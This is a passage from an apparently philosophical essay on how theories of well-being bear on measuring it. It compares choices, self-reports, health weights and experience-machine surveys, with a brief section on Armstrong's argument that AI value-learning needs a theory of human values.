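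Plant argues that the difference between getting what one wants and thinking that one has got it does not separate the two theories, because each has versions of both kinds. Sumner counts a person's satisfaction only if it would persist once they learned the facts, while some desire theorists hold that well-being consists in believing that one is getting what one wants.

Plant rejects the life-satisfaction theory, whether or not it is distinct. He objects that it makes well-being too easy to change. Suppose someone who has studied some philosophy decided yesterday that this was all that mattered in their life, and decides today that all that matters is being King of England. The theory implies that they have gone from the best possible life to the worst, though only their opinion has changed. Plant also objects that babies and most animals cannot judge their lives as a whole, so the theory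 implies that nothing can be good or bad for them, and that setting fire to a dog would not make it worse off.

He nevertheless thinks that life-satisfaction surveys are useful, because a measure can carry information even if the theory associated with it is false. Between 96% and 99% of people asked the question answer it, and people who report more dissatisfaction with their jobs are more likely to leave them later. This evidence suggests that satisfaction ratings mean something, but it doesn't settle what they mean. Someone may leave a job because it makes them miserable or because they want to do something else with their life.

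Plant's objections to the theory do not count equally against the measure. If people rarely change their minds about what matters on a whim, the King of England example does not undermine a survey, although it remains a counterexample to the theory. Babies and animals are a problem for both the theory and the measure, since they cannot answer the question. A hedonist assessing a baby's well-being would have to look for other signs of pleasure and pain.

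For adults, a hedonist could use life satisfaction as a stand-in for feeling, but Plant argues that it would not be ideal, because satisfaction with one's life is only one of the things that can feel good. In an earlier version of the paper, Plant (2023) compares a hedonist who measures only life satisfaction to someone who thinks that only our happiness on Tuesdays matters. He adds that under the other theories, it would be a surprising coincidence if life satisfaction were the ideal measure. This is a fair point about ideal measures, but a ministry has to choose among the measures it can get, and it would be less surprising if life satisfaction were sometimes the best of those.

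### Combining choices with self-reports

A measure can belong to more than one column of the table. In *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024) assume a desire-satisfaction theory but argue that choices alone cannot show how far people's desires are satisfied, because people may care about the experience of choosing as well as what they get.

They borrow an example about Norma, who has to divide some money between herself and a friend. She would love to have all of it, but she would feel terrible if she were responsible for leaving her friend with nothing. Suppose there are 10 dollars, each dollar she keeps is worth 1 to her, and the guilt of choosing to keep everything subtracts 8. Keeping everything is then worth 10 − 8 = 2 and an equal split is worth 5, so she splits the money. But if someone else decided to give her everything, she would feel no guilt and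 the result would be worth 10.

An economist who looked only at her choice would conclude that she would rather receive half the money than all of it. Asking her whether she wants someone else to decide and give her all of it wouldn't help, because she would feel responsible for saying yes.

The general problem is easy to state. Let X be the set of options a person has, x the option she picks and U(X, x) how well the result satisfies her desires. Her choices can show which x is best for her within a given X. But suppose we add any amount W(X) that depends only on which options she has:

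U(X, x) + W(X)

The addition raises or lowers every option in X by the same amount, so she makes the same choices as before. We cannot tell from those choices whether she would be better off with a different set of options, which is what a government needs to know before it bans something or makes it compulsory.

Self-reports can include the guilt, but they raise another problem. Norma may report some guilt, some pride and some satisfaction with the money, and the analyst needs a rule for combining them. Bernheim and colleagues think it would be arbitrary to use whatever she happens to mean by "happiness" as the rule. They propose taking the rule from her choices:

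1. Ask people which feelings they expect from each option.
2. Use their choices to estimate how much weight they give to each feeling.
3. Apply those weights to the feelings they expect in situations where someone else decides.

They tried this in an online experiment in which people divided money with a partner. Sometimes the participant chose between two divisions, sometimes a computer chose, and sometimes the participant could quietly opt out. The estimated weights implied that people were better off with any given division when the computer had picked it without revealing the alternative, and that this difference was larger for less equal divisions. Standard methods, which rely on what people choose for themselves, therefore overstated how much participants gained from receiving a more equal division. In some cases this could make participants seem to prefer receiving the more equal division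 when they preferred receiving the less equal one.

The experiment also counts against using happiness or satisfaction alone. Other feelings helped predict people's choices even after the economists accounted for both, and some combinations of feelings ranked differently under the estimated weights than under people's ratings of their own happiness and satisfaction.

Dividing money in an experiment is unlike most decisions, though in further surveys people said that unpleasant emotions made them put off important decisions about their finances, health and careers. But they expected to benefit more from some interventions to improve their behaviour, such as regular reminders, if taking part was voluntary, so people don't always prefer to have someone else decide.

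These results give a desire theorist a reason to collect self-reports as well as choices. Mira might pay more for B because she would feel guilty about choosing to leave her mother, but be delighted if her employer sent her to A. Her rents would then be a poor guide to whether the transfer would be good for her.

The method of Bernheim and colleagues is also limited, because it describes every outcome by the feelings people expect from it. This may work for dividing a sum of money. But if Mira wants her mother to have company, and not just to feel good about it, no list of Mira's feelings will fully describe what she wants. A desire theorist who thinks that an undiscovered deception harms a person would object for the same reason.

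### The target and the instrument

Dolan and Peasgood (2008), in *Measuring well‐being for public policy*, propose three tests for a measure. It should measure the right sort of concept for public policy, measure it well, and give policymakers information they can readily use. A theory of well-being bears mainly on the first test, because it identifies what to measure, such as pleasure or the satisfaction of desires. To find out whether a diary or a record of rents measures it well, researchers have to study how people report, predict and choose.

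The theory must first describe its target in enough detail, for example by saying how to add up pleasures or which desires count. Until it does, researchers can check whether Mira's diary accurately records her tiredness on a Tuesday, but not whether it ranks her towns correctly overall.

In Mira's case each theory seemed to select one measure, but only because we supposed that the researcher had already removed every error. Once we know that she really feels best in A, a hedonist no longer needs a measure of her feelings. A researcher in a real town would know only what she wrote in her diary and paid in rent. Two hedonists could then disagree about which to trust, and further evidence about her feelings might settle the matter. A hedonist and a desire theorist might both rely on her rents, but if she later said that she had been miserable in B and would make the same choice again, only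 the hedonist would have to conclude that the rents had been misleading.

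## How often the measures disagree, and what a theory would change

Real data are messier than Mira's table, but economists and psychologists have compared people's choices, feelings and circumstances often enough to give some idea of how common conflicts are. The reasons the measures conflict also matter.

A disagreement from error occurs when a measure is wrong for a reason that nobody would defend. Someone may forecast her feelings badly, choose out of habit, or use a survey's rating scale differently from other people. Anyone who wants to know how her life is going should want to correct these errors, whatever their theory of well-being. A disagreement of value would remain after every such correction, because the measures record different things that might matter. *A Reformed Division of Labor for the Science of Well-Being* similarly distinguishes gaps due to faulty methods from gaps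 due to rival ideas of what to measure, and predicts that better methods will close only the first kind.

### Choosing what would make you less happy

In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) surveyed 2,699 people in the United States: 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, 1,000 adults in a nationally representative telephone survey, and 633 students at Cornell University. Each person read one or more of 13 imaginary decisions. In one, a job pays $80,000 a year and allows 7.5 hours of sleep a night, while another pays $140,000 but has unusual hours and allows only 6. For each decision, most people said which option they would choose and which would make them happier or more satisfied.

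When people say that one job would make them happier but that they would take the other, bad forecasting can't explain the difference. If a woman wrongly believes that the extra money will make her happier, she should pick the better-paid job in answer to both questions. So people whose answers differ seem to want something besides their own happiness.

On average the two answers agreed 83% of the time, but agreement varied a great deal between decisions:

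| Decision | Sample | Same option both times | Happier with first, would choose second | Happier with second, would choose first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple or orange | Students | 95% | 3% | 2% |
| Sleep or income | National | 92% | 7% | 1% |
| Sleep or income | Patients | 87% | 12% | 1% |
| Friends or income | Patients | 84% | 14% | 2% |
| Education or social life | Students | 75% | 3% | 22% |
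| Interest or career | Students | 62% | 35% | 3% |

(The students could also answer that the options would make them equally happy, and the table leaves those answers out.)

Almost everyone who gave different answers about sleep and income expected to be happier with the sleep but would take the money. If these disagreements were random slips, they would go in both directions about equally often, as they nearly do for the fruit. In all seven decisions between money and something else, more people chose the money than expected it to make them happier.

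If these people's expectations are right, a hedonist should say they would be better off in the job with more sleep. A desire theorist should say the better-paid job is better for them, if their answers show what they really want. An objective-list theorist can't say which job is better until she decides how much lost sleep $60,000 a year makes up for.

Benjamin and colleagues checked for several kinds of error. When they asked the students whether any such reversals had been mistakes, only 7% said yes. They also asked many people which option they would *want* themselves to choose, since someone might take the money out of weakness and wish that she wouldn't. The answer differed from the predicted choice in 28% of cases. The main finding, that things other than happiness helped to explain people's choices, held when they dropped those cases and when they corrected for random error using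 230 students who took the survey twice.

Asking the same people both questions may have made them look for a contrast between the two. The share choosing an option differed from the share expecting to be happier with it by an average of 10.8 percentage points when the same people answered both questions, and by 7.4 points when separate groups each answered one. Perhaps a third of the larger gap therefore came from the design of the survey.

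Most of the remaining gap looks like a disagreement about value. Many students said they were giving up some of their own happiness for their family and friends, or for long-term goals such as a successful career. In the statistical analysis, a student's own happiness was by far the best single predictor of choice. A sense of purpose, control over one's life, the family's happiness and social status also helped predict choice after controlling for the student's own happiness. These other factors added the most predictive power in decisions like those students had named as important in their own lives.

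Some of these explanations are awkward for the desire theorist, though. A student who takes a dull internship to please her parents may be choosing what is best for them and not for herself, like Jill drinking water because of her promise. Other explanations are compatible with hedonism. Some students predicted only how they would feel in the few minutes after choosing, and a hedonist could also tell them to put up with a dull summer for the sake of a more enjoyable career. But reversals were just as common (22%) among students who predicted their happiness with life as a whole.

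Twenty-three percent of the students thought they would have regretted a reversal. A hedonist might take this as a sign that they were choosing badly. But most students didn't expect regret, and the hedonist would have to say that these students were wrong about what is good for them even though they had made no mistake about what would happen.

### Where medical students want to train

Hypothetical choices have no consequences, so the same economists next studied a real one. In *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?* (2014), they surveyed 561 students from 23 American medical schools who had just ranked the hospital programmes where they wanted to spend the next three to seven years. A national system matches students to programmes, and its rules give students almost no reason to misstate their preferences. The students had also visited the programmes and thought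 about the decision for months.

Each student rated her four favourite programmes from 1 to 100 on how happy she would feel on a typical day there, how satisfied she would be with her life, and where the programme would put her on a ladder from the worst possible life to the best. She also rated nine features, such as the programme's prestige and the social life she expected. The economists then estimated how much weight each feature had in her choices and in each of her predictions. In this table, a weight of 1 is the average size of the nine weights in that column:

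| Feature | Choice | Daily happiness | Life satisfaction | Ladder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prestige and status | 1.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Desirable for partner | 1.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Career prospects | 1.7 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Social life | 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Life seems worthwhile | 2.4 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.2 |

Suppose one programme scores 10 points higher than another on prestige. The students' choices imply that the other would need a social life about 16 points better to make up for it. Their expected life satisfaction implies that 3 points would be enough, and their expected daily happiness gives prestige no weight. Across the nine features, the median gap between a feature's weight in a prediction and its weight in choice was 63% for the ladder, 73% for life satisfaction and 99% for daily happiness.

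The measures agreed much more closely on which of two programmes was better. The programme a student preferred had higher daily happiness in 52% of pairs, the same in 27% and lower in 21%. For the ladder, the figures were 65%, 18% and 17%. A hedonist who went by daily happiness would reverse the student's order in about one pair in five and would have no preference in more than a quarter.

The rankings mostly agree, even though the weights can differ so much, because good features tend to come together. In 16% of pairs, one programme was at least as good as the other on all nine features, so the weights made no difference. The measures also agreed more when the options were further apart. Leaving out ties, the ladder agreed with the student's choice in 78% of comparisons between her first and second programmes, and in 90% of comparisons between her first and fourth.

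A hedonist might object that daily happiness during training is the wrong thing to compare, because young doctors accept some miserable years in exchange for better ones later. The economists tested this by also asking how happy each student expected to be in the first ten years of her career, in the rest of it and after retirement. They combined the four predictions into the weighted score that best predicted the students' choices. This score still ranked 28% of pairs in the opposite order from the student, and the weights it gave to features were almost as far from those in the students' choices as the weights for daily happiness during training were.

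Those best-fitting weights also discounted future happiness by about 9% a year. At that rate, a happy year three decades away counts about 6% as much as one now. A hedonist who thinks every year of a life counts equally would call this impatience a mistake. But a score with equal weights would probably match the students' choices even less well, since the economists chose the original weights to fit those choices.

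Some of the gap may come from students choosing for somebody else. A partner's wishes counted for much more in their choices than in their predictions. About 17% said that the ranking they submitted was not their "true preference order", and most of those who explained why mentioned family or location. Fewer than 1% said they had made a mistake. The gap remained when the economists left out that 17%, and when they used the order those students called their true one in place of the submitted one.

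The real disagreement may be larger than these figures suggest, for two reasons. The students had recently committed to a ranking, and they may have rated their first choice more highly on everything to justify it. Their predictions could also be wrong. Benjamin and colleagues cite earlier research in which the quality of people's social life was more closely related to how happy they turned out to be than to how happy they had expected to be. If this is also true of young doctors, their choices give social life less weight than it has in their actual happiness, by an even wider margin than these figures show.

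### Weights for health

Many health services compare treatments for very different conditions using the quality-adjusted life year, which weights each year of life by the person's state of health, on a scale where 0 is as bad as being dead and 1 is full health. Ten years in a state scored 0.7 count as seven quality-adjusted life years. The scores usually come from preferences. Researchers describe a state, such as having some problems walking, and ask members of the public how much of their life they would give up to avoid it.

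One could instead compare the reported well-being of people in each health state with that of people in good health. *Valuing Health* (Dolan and Metcalfe, 2012) compared the two approaches for EQ-5D, a short questionnaire about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. The well-being approach gave more weight to mental health and less to physical health than the preference approach did. *Losing Sight of the Wood for the Trees* (Dolan, Lee and Peasgood, 2012) reached a similar conclusion about mental health using life satisfaction data from a large British household survey. Findings on pain are mixed.

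The choice of measure could change which treatments a health service pays for. In an invented example, one treatment restores a patient's mobility and another, for the same cost, relieves a patient's depression. If the service uses preferences, which put the improvements at 0.15 and 0.10 a year, it should fund the mobility treatment. It should fund the depression treatment if it uses well-being reports, which put them at 0.05 and 0.20. A hedonist would start from the well-being figures and a desire theorist from the preferences. Mobility and mental health could both be on an objective list, so a list theorist would need some further reason to choose between the two sets of weights.

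Part of the disagreement is probably error, since most people who answer the preference questions have never lived in the state they are valuing and may forget that they would partly get used to it. *Sick but satisfied* (Dolan, Kavetsos and Tsuchiya, 2013) used a survey designed to correct this by including in the description of each state how satisfied a person in it would be with their life or health. If people given this information still gave up as much time to avoid poor mobility, their preference would look less like a forecast of their satisfaction and more like a judgement about what matters. The colostomy patients' willingness to give up years of life may be such a judgement.

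*Subjective wellbeing versus utility*, a working paper on health questionnaires, argues that measures of subjective well-being and utility seem to conflict largely because the usual questionnaires leave out things that affect how people feel. It reports that EQ-5D is among the worst questionnaires at accounting for differences in well-being, whereas AQoL-8D, which asks more about psychological and social life, accounts for them fully. This explanation is plausible, but AQoL-8D asks directly about happiness, so it is not surprising that its scores predict well-being. Even when two scores are closely related across a population, they can rank a mobility treatment and a depression treatment in opposite orders.

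Well-being reports also have faults. For example, patients who have lowered their standards may say they are satisfied. *Are subjective well-being measures any better than decision utility measures?*, a reply to Dolan, accepts many of his criticisms of preference surveys but finds no definitive evidence that the well-being measures then in use were better.

### Leaving Facebook

In the studies of jobs and hospitals, people only predicted how they would feel. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri and colleagues (2020) compared how much money people demanded to leave Facebook with how they felt afterwards. They asked users how much they would have to be paid to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. They then randomly picked some of those who would accept a moderate sum and paid them to deactivate.

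Judging by the payments people asked for to give up Facebook, an economist would say that taking it away without compensation would harm them. But those who left reported slightly higher well-being than those who stayed, so a hedonist could say that taking it away would do most of them a little good. A list theorist would count the extra time that those who left spent with friends and family as a benefit, and their poorer knowledge of the news as a loss.

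This gap looks more like error than the one in the hospital rankings does. After the four weeks, people who had left Facebook used it less than the others did, and they asked for less money to stay off it again. Perhaps they had overestimated how much they would miss it, or had been opening it mainly out of habit. If so, a desire theorist who counts informed preferences could give more weight to the lower amount they asked for after the break.

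A month away may also have changed what people wanted. Someone who stops speaking a language may miss it less each year, but that doesn't show she was wrong to value it. People still wanted to be paid for a second month, even though they knew what the first had been like. They may have been asking partly for compensation for things they valued apart from their mood, such as hearing about a cousin's wedding.

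### Finding the worst off

Governments also use these measures to compare people, for example to decide who needs help most. In *Does the Choice of Well-Being Measure Matter Empirically?* (2016), Koen Decancq and Dirk Neumann used a large German household survey to score the same people on five measures: income, an index of living conditions, life satisfaction, equivalent income, and a measure based on people's preferences between gambles. The people at the bottom differed considerably from one measure to another, and very few were in the lowest tenth on all five.

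The theories would direct help to different people here. A hedonist would focus on those with low life satisfaction, lacking a better measure of their feelings, and a list theorist on those with poor conditions. A desire theorist could use either of two measures. Adler and Decancq explain that equivalent income uses only how a person ranks combinations of goods such as income and health, while the other measure also uses how she ranks gambles over them. Suppose two women have the same income and health and rank every combination in the same way, but one is much more reluctant to gamble. Their equivalent incomes must be equal, but their scores on the other measure can differ. Both measures are consistent with each woman's ranking of her own options, so an analyst can't decide which to use to compare the women just by deferring to preferences. Incomplete preferences raised the same problem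 in Burone and Decancq's Dutch data.

The German comparison certainly contains some error too, since dissatisfied people who avoid low numbers on surveys may not appear in the bottom tenth on life satisfaction. But correcting that error would still leave a poor man who enjoys his life below a miserable rich woman on income and above her on life satisfaction, so some of the mismatch exists because the two measures are meant to capture different things.

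Seth Margolis and colleagues (2021) report a seemingly more reassuring result in *Empirical Relationships Among Five Types of Well-Being*. They compared questionnaires for pleasant feeling, life satisfaction, the fulfilment of desires, and two kinds of objective good. They wrote the desire questionnaire themselves because they could find no existing one. All the measures correlated highly with one another, though generally not perfectly, even after correction for random error in the answers. People who tend to give cheerful answers will do so on every questionnaire, so the true correlations could be lower.

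Two measures can correlate highly and still disagree a great deal about who is worst off. Suppose they correlate at 0.8 and follow a joint normal distribution. They will put about 80% of pairs of people in the same order, but only about 56% of those in the bottom tenth on one measure will be in the bottom tenth on the other. A researcher who wants to know whether exercise is good for people in general might safely use either measure, but a ministry that can afford to help a tenth of the population would send almost half of its money to different people depending on which measure it used.

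### How often a theory would reverse a verdict

If we take people's answers at face value, a hedonist and a desire theorist would give opposite verdicts on about one in six of the imaginary decisions and about one in five pairs of hospital programmes. They would almost never disagree about the choice between an apple and an orange, but they would disagree more than a third of the time about the students' choice between an interesting option and a useful one.

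These rates depend heavily on which options the researchers offered. Benjamin and colleagues asked some patients to choose between a life with more income and one with a lasting legacy, in three versions with different incomes. Among those who answered consistently as the income rose, an average of 12% chose the life they expected to be less happy at any one income, but 22% did so at one or more of the three. A survey that offers only one income will therefore miss many people who would evidently give up some happiness for something else at a different income.

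Correcting errors could also raise or lower the rates of disagreement. Some reversals would disappear if people resisted temptation or did not feel they had to give contrasting answers. But new conflicts would appear. If a man takes a better-paid job because he wrongly expects it to make him happier, his choice agrees with his prediction and the survey records no conflict. Once he has learned how he feels in the job, he might move back, or he might still want the money. He and a hedonist would disagree about what is best for him only if he still wanted the money.

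A theory can change a decision even when everyone agrees about which things are good. Suppose a quieter street raises a household's life satisfaction by 0.2 points and an extra $1,000 a year raises it by 0.1. Judged by life satisfaction, the quiet is worth $2,000 a year. But people seem to give money more weight when they choose than when they predict their happiness. If they give money twice as much weight when they choose, and quiet the same weight, then judged by their choices the quiet is worth only $1,000 a year. A scheme that costs $1,500 per household would go ahead on the first figure but not the second, although quiet streets count as good under both theories.

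Much less is known about how often an objective-list theory would reverse the other theories' rankings. The hospital survey recorded nine features of each programme, and a list theorist might accept some of them, such as friendship or a life that seems worthwhile, as good in themselves. If she accepted all nine, she could rank the two programmes without weighting the features in only 16% of pairs. In the other 84%, each programme was better on at least one feature, so whether she agreed with the student would depend on the weights she chose.

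## Can a theory be chosen without begging the question?

Surveys can show a government how often people's choices and feelings disagree, but not which to follow when nobody has made a mistake. Under the theory-first approach, philosophers must work out what well-being is before anyone chooses a measure. Scientists would then build a measure of whatever the right theory counts as good, and that measure would settle cases like Mira's. But it is hard to find reasons for a theory that don't already depend on trusting one of the measures.

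### Why a theory might have to come first

Stuart Armstrong, who with Sören Mindermann proved that behaviour alone cannot reveal what people want, has also argued that we need a theory of human values for AI systems that would have to work out what people value. Such a system could look at what people choose, what they say they value, or emotions such as joy and regret. Its designers could also specify a procedure for constructing a person's values, such as asking what the person would want if wiser and better informed.

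In everyday life these methods roughly agree. Someone who regrets a choice will usually complain about it and avoid it next time. Armstrong compares this to a town that has only sunny days and snowstorms. Air pressure, wind speed, cloud cover and temperature all change together, so residents can use any one of them in place of the others. But if the town starts to get rain, or dull days without snow, the four readings no longer match.

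Armstrong expects AI to put people in situations as unfamiliar as rain would be in that town. Some would be welcome, such as a world without absolute poverty. People's choices might then favour one option, their stated values another and their regrets a third. He thinks that by then neither choices nor regrets would reliably track the other or anything more fundamental, so it would be a mistake to ask simply which of the two to follow. We would have to ask which method best matches people's values in the new situation, which would require a definition of values.

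The methods also fail in ordinary situations. In 1919 some Chicago White Sox baseball players were trying to lose, so anyone who assumed they wanted to win would have misread their goals. People in court may not state their real values, and people who go to a horror film have chosen to be frightened. We usually recognise and allow for these exceptions. But Armstrong points out that we have no clear rule for doing so, that people disagree about some cases, and that one person's judgements may not be consistent. A theory would give us a principled way to make these corrections.

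The argument applies to Mira even though no AI is involved. Her researcher needs some idea of what the records are supposed to show before he can call a diary entry or a rent mistaken.

Critics of Armstrong's argument suggested leaving the question to a simulated group of idealised people with good information and plenty of time to work out what human values are. One critic asked how we could expect to do better ourselves if we can't trust the group's answer. The group could also look for flaws in its own procedure, for example by isolating some members and having the rest check on them.

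Armstrong replied that social pressure could lead the group astray, or its members could become twisted in ways nobody predicted. Since we can already describe how the group might get the answer wrong, its answer can't be what we mean by human values. He also worried that the members might notice a problem only after they altered themselves. But he agreed with another critic that people might not need a complete theory before handing over the question, as long as they had identified enough of the critical considerations.

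This is a large concession, since a partial theory might then be enough to get started. But the proposal doesn't avoid the dispute, because someone still has to decide who belongs to the group and what would make them wiser. A hedonist might want people who have experienced many kinds of pleasure, while a desire theorist might ask Mira's own better-informed self.

The philosopher Nicole Hassoun defends a theory-first approach to the science of well-being. In work that Fumagalli quotes in *A Reformed Division of Labor for the Science of Well-Being*, she recommends that scientists start with a theory they have good reason to accept and only then look for a way to measure what it describes. She warns that scientists without an adequate theory often use the wrong measures for their purposes or fail to measure what matters.

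One of the three challenges Fumagalli lists to approaches like hers is that philosophers have disagreed about well-being for thousands of years, and scientists can't wait for them to agree. He replies that the best theories still agree about many things, such as that health tends to make people better off, and that this is often enough to evaluate a policy. That is a good defence of funding a vaccine, but it doesn't help in Mira's case, because her towns rank differently under each theory.

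Another challenge is that philosophers' theories have become too abstract to measure. For example, it may be very hard to find out which desires a person would keep if fully informed. Fumagalli accepts that scientists may choose between measures partly by how practical they are, but denies that this affects what well-being is. This seems right, because affection could still do people good even if nobody could measure it.

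The last challenge, contextualism, is that "well-being" may mean different things in different contexts. A doctor and an economist use the word for different purposes, and what counts as well-being for a child may not count for an adult. Fumagalli replies that the best measure can vary with the context even if well-being itself does not. Contextualism would also be an awkward way to settle Mira's case. Her move affects her health, finances and family, so someone would have to decide which context it belonged to, and that choice could determine which town ranked first.

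### Supporting a theory with its own measure

Suppose a hedonist argues that hedonism must be right because it ranks Town A first, and that A really is best for Mira because her diary shows she felt best there. The argument is circular, since only a hedonist would take the diary to settle which town is best. Passing this test is also no evidence for hedonism, because hedonism would have passed whether or not it was true. If Mira had felt best in C, hedonism would have ranked C first, and the diary would have seemed to confirm that too.

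Desire theorists can make the same mistake. If Mira said she would sign the lease in B again, her preference would look stable. But a hedonist can accept that she prefers B and still deny that getting what she prefers is what makes her life go well.

Circular reasoning can be harder to see in research papers. Fumagalli criticises scientists who think that data can define well-being as well as measure it. He cites Paul Frijters and colleagues, who found that people with higher well-being scores also showed more positive emotional expressions, and inferred that subjective well-being corresponds to emotional expression. Such a correlation, like the one between happiness ratings and cortisol, is evidence that people are reporting a real feeling. To conclude that the scores track how well their lives are going, we must also show that the feeling is good for them, which no correlation can establish.

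A theory can gain some support from cases whose answer we already know. Almost everyone believes that a week of toothache is worse for a person than a week without it, and would reject a theory that implied otherwise. Relying on this belief doesn't beg the question, because people held it before they had any theory. But as in Armstrong's town, the easy cases are the ones in which everything agrees. Hedonists, desire theorists and list theorists all give the right answer about toothache, so it doesn't help us choose between them.

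### Refuting a theory with a rival's measure

To choose between the theories, philosophers look for cases in which the theories conflict. The best known is the experience machine, which Robert Nozick described in 1974. The machine would stimulate your brain so that you seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while you were floating in a tank with electrodes attached to your head. You could choose the experiences in advance, and once inside you wouldn't know that they were artificial. Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug in.

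Philosophers long treated the refusal to plug in as a decisive objection to hedonism. They argued that if well-being is pleasure and the machine offers more of it, plugging in should be better for you, so your refusal shows that something else matters.

As an argument against a hedonist, this has the same fault as citing Mira's rents. It uses what people would choose as evidence of what is good for them, which is the desire theorist's method. A hedonist can reply that people also chose the longer trial of cold water. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* makes a related objection, that we can't deduce that reality is valuable from the fact that most people value it. It considers a weaker argument more convincing. On this argument, the best explanation of why so many people refuse is that they care about reality for its own sake because it is good for them.

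Whether that is the best explanation depends partly on psychology. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers 2013), 66 of the 79 students given Nozick's original case (84%) preferred reality. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of those who refused the machine gave reasons that ignored the instructions, such as a worry that it would break down. Others mentioned their responsibilities to other people, which may be an excellent reason to refuse but doesn't concern their own well-being. Philosophers may be no better at following the instructions. In a study by Guido Löhr, 46% of the philosophers who chose reality misimagined the case in some way, compared with 39% of the non-philosophers who chose reality.

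Some people may also refuse because they don't like change. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this by asking students to imagine learning that they had been in a machine all along and could choose to leave. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that 54% chose reality when they knew nothing about their real life, 13% when their real life was in a maximum-security prison, and 50% when they were really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. De Brigard concluded that people value the life they are used to, whether or not it is real. He still holds this view in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), where he also mentions risk aversion.

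Each group had only about 24 students, and De Brigard's explanation isn't the only possible one. The philosopher Basil Smith pointed out that anyone who left the machine would lose the people and places they knew. Someone who stays to keep her friends may have a good reason, so we can't assume that her choice reflects a bias.

Weijers tried to remove the preference for familiar things by asking about a stranger called Boris. Boris has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches, and nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one or the other for the rest of his life, and he won't remember choosing. Weijers asked about 80 students what would be the best thing for Boris to do for himself, and 55% said he should choose the machine, about 40 percentage points more than for Nozick's version. *There's No Place Like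 Home* (Weijers, 2019) attributes 16 of those points to removing distracting details, 12 to choosing for a stranger, and 12 to giving the stranger a history in both worlds.

In the same presentation, Weijers reports a test of how much other people matter. He asked 140 American adults whether accepting a permanent place in a machine would be best for them, and 42% said yes. He then told another 101 people that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own and would never be in contact with them again, and 68% said yes. Many of those who favour reality therefore seem to value it largely for real relationships with people they already know.

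| Version of the case | Favoured the machine |
|---|---|
| Nozick's original | 16% |
| De Brigard: already inside, nothing known about real life | 46% |
| De Brigard: already inside, real life is in prison | 87% |
| De Brigard: already inside, real life is in Monaco | 50% |
| Weijers: Boris, machine much more enjoyable | 55% |
| Weijers: own life, family and friends outside | 42% |
| Weijers: own life, family and friends in other machines | 68% |

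These results undermine the claim that nearly everyone would refuse, but they don't show that hedonism is true. If choices don't measure well-being, refusals can't refute hedonism, but acceptances can't support it either. De Brigard's figures also suggest that many people care about both pleasure and reality. Rowland (2017) points out in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that far more people preferred the machine to prison than preferred it to Monaco. People who care about both could think that reality is good for people but that a great deal of extra pleasure is worth more.

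The machine is also an awkward case for the desire theory. Most people want to live in the real world, so the theory implies that entering the machine would be bad for them. But some people want to enter, and the theory implies that doing so would be good for them. Anyone who thinks life in the machine is poor for everybody needs some other objection to hedonism.

### Asking for a judgement instead of a choice

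Some philosophers reply that the machine was meant to make us judge which life is better for the person who lives it, not to find out what people prefer. A judgement of value is not choice data, since a woman can judge that her sister's life is going better than her own without wanting to swap.

Eden Lin defends this approach in *How to Use the Experience Machine* (2016). He asks us to compare two lives that feel exactly the same from the inside. In life A, a person has real friends and real achievements. In life B, a machine produces the same experiences. His argument is short:

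1. A is higher in well-being than B.
2. If hedonism is true, A is not higher in well-being than B.
3. So hedonism is false.

Lin says the argument includes no claim about what we desire, what we value or whether we would plug in. Nobody moves from one life to the other, so a dislike of change can't affect the comparison. He is more cautious than earlier critics of hedonism, concluding that the machine gives us some reason to reject the theory but doesn't decisively rule it out.

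Rowland surveyed people about a similar comparison. He changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy in either life, and asked 81 people online what would be best for Boris himself. Seventy-three of them (90%) chose the real life. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

Rowland didn't let people answer that the two lives would be equally good, which is what a hedonist should say. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a serious flaw. Rowland had anticipated the objection and replied that only one of the 73 people said in their explanation that they would have answered "equally good". He also argued that people who saw no difference should have split about evenly between the two lives.

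But they might not have split evenly. Suppose someone is 95% confident that hedonism is true. She thinks there is a 5% chance that reality makes a life better and almost no chance that it makes a life worse. Since the two lives are equally happy, Boris loses nothing if she chooses reality for him, and she should do so even though she is nearly certain that it makes no difference. In *Freebie Problem*, Weijers and Nicholls (2018) also ask how Lin knows that his first premise is true, and answer that it rests on judgements about value.

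That description of the premise is fair, but it doesn't show that the argument begs the question. A theory's supporters can have reason to accept a premise that contradicts it. Many hedonists may feel that A is the better life, and if they do, they have evidence against their own view, though they can still try to explain the feeling away. The philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suggest that we prefer A because the person in it does some good in the world, which makes it a morally better life but not a better one for her. If a hedonist feels no inclination to rank A higher, Lin's argument gives her no reason to change her mind.

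Asking for judgements therefore avoids the circularity of relying on choices, but the argument then works only on people who share the judgement. And if Mira's researcher gives up hedonism because he thinks A is the better life, he still can't conclude that her rents are the right measure. A list theorist can say that real friendship is good for people whether or not they want it, and would use the indicators instead.

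### Adaptation and the same difficulty

Arguments from adaptive preference may also beg the question. When Sen says that an underfed woman is deprived even if she is content, as the widows of Singur may have been, he assumes that food and health are good for her whatever she wants or feels. A hedonist could ask why that is so if the woman truly feels fine and will go on feeling fine. If the answer is that her nutrition is poor, it relies on the list theorist's indicators to refute hedonism.

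As with the machine, the list theorist can do better by describing the woman's life in full and asking whether it is going well for her. Many people who have never thought about theories of well-being will say that it isn't, and so will some who thought they were hedonists. But they may be assuming that a hungry person must be suffering, just as people assume that the experience machine will break down. To test the theory, they would have to imagine that she feels no pain or tiredness and has lost no pleasures, which would make her quite unlike any underfed person they could meet.

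An argument against a desire theory can also start from something the desire theorist accepts, such as what the women near Mahabubnagar wanted once they were informed. But that gives the theorist a reason to distrust the women's earlier wants, not to give up the theory.

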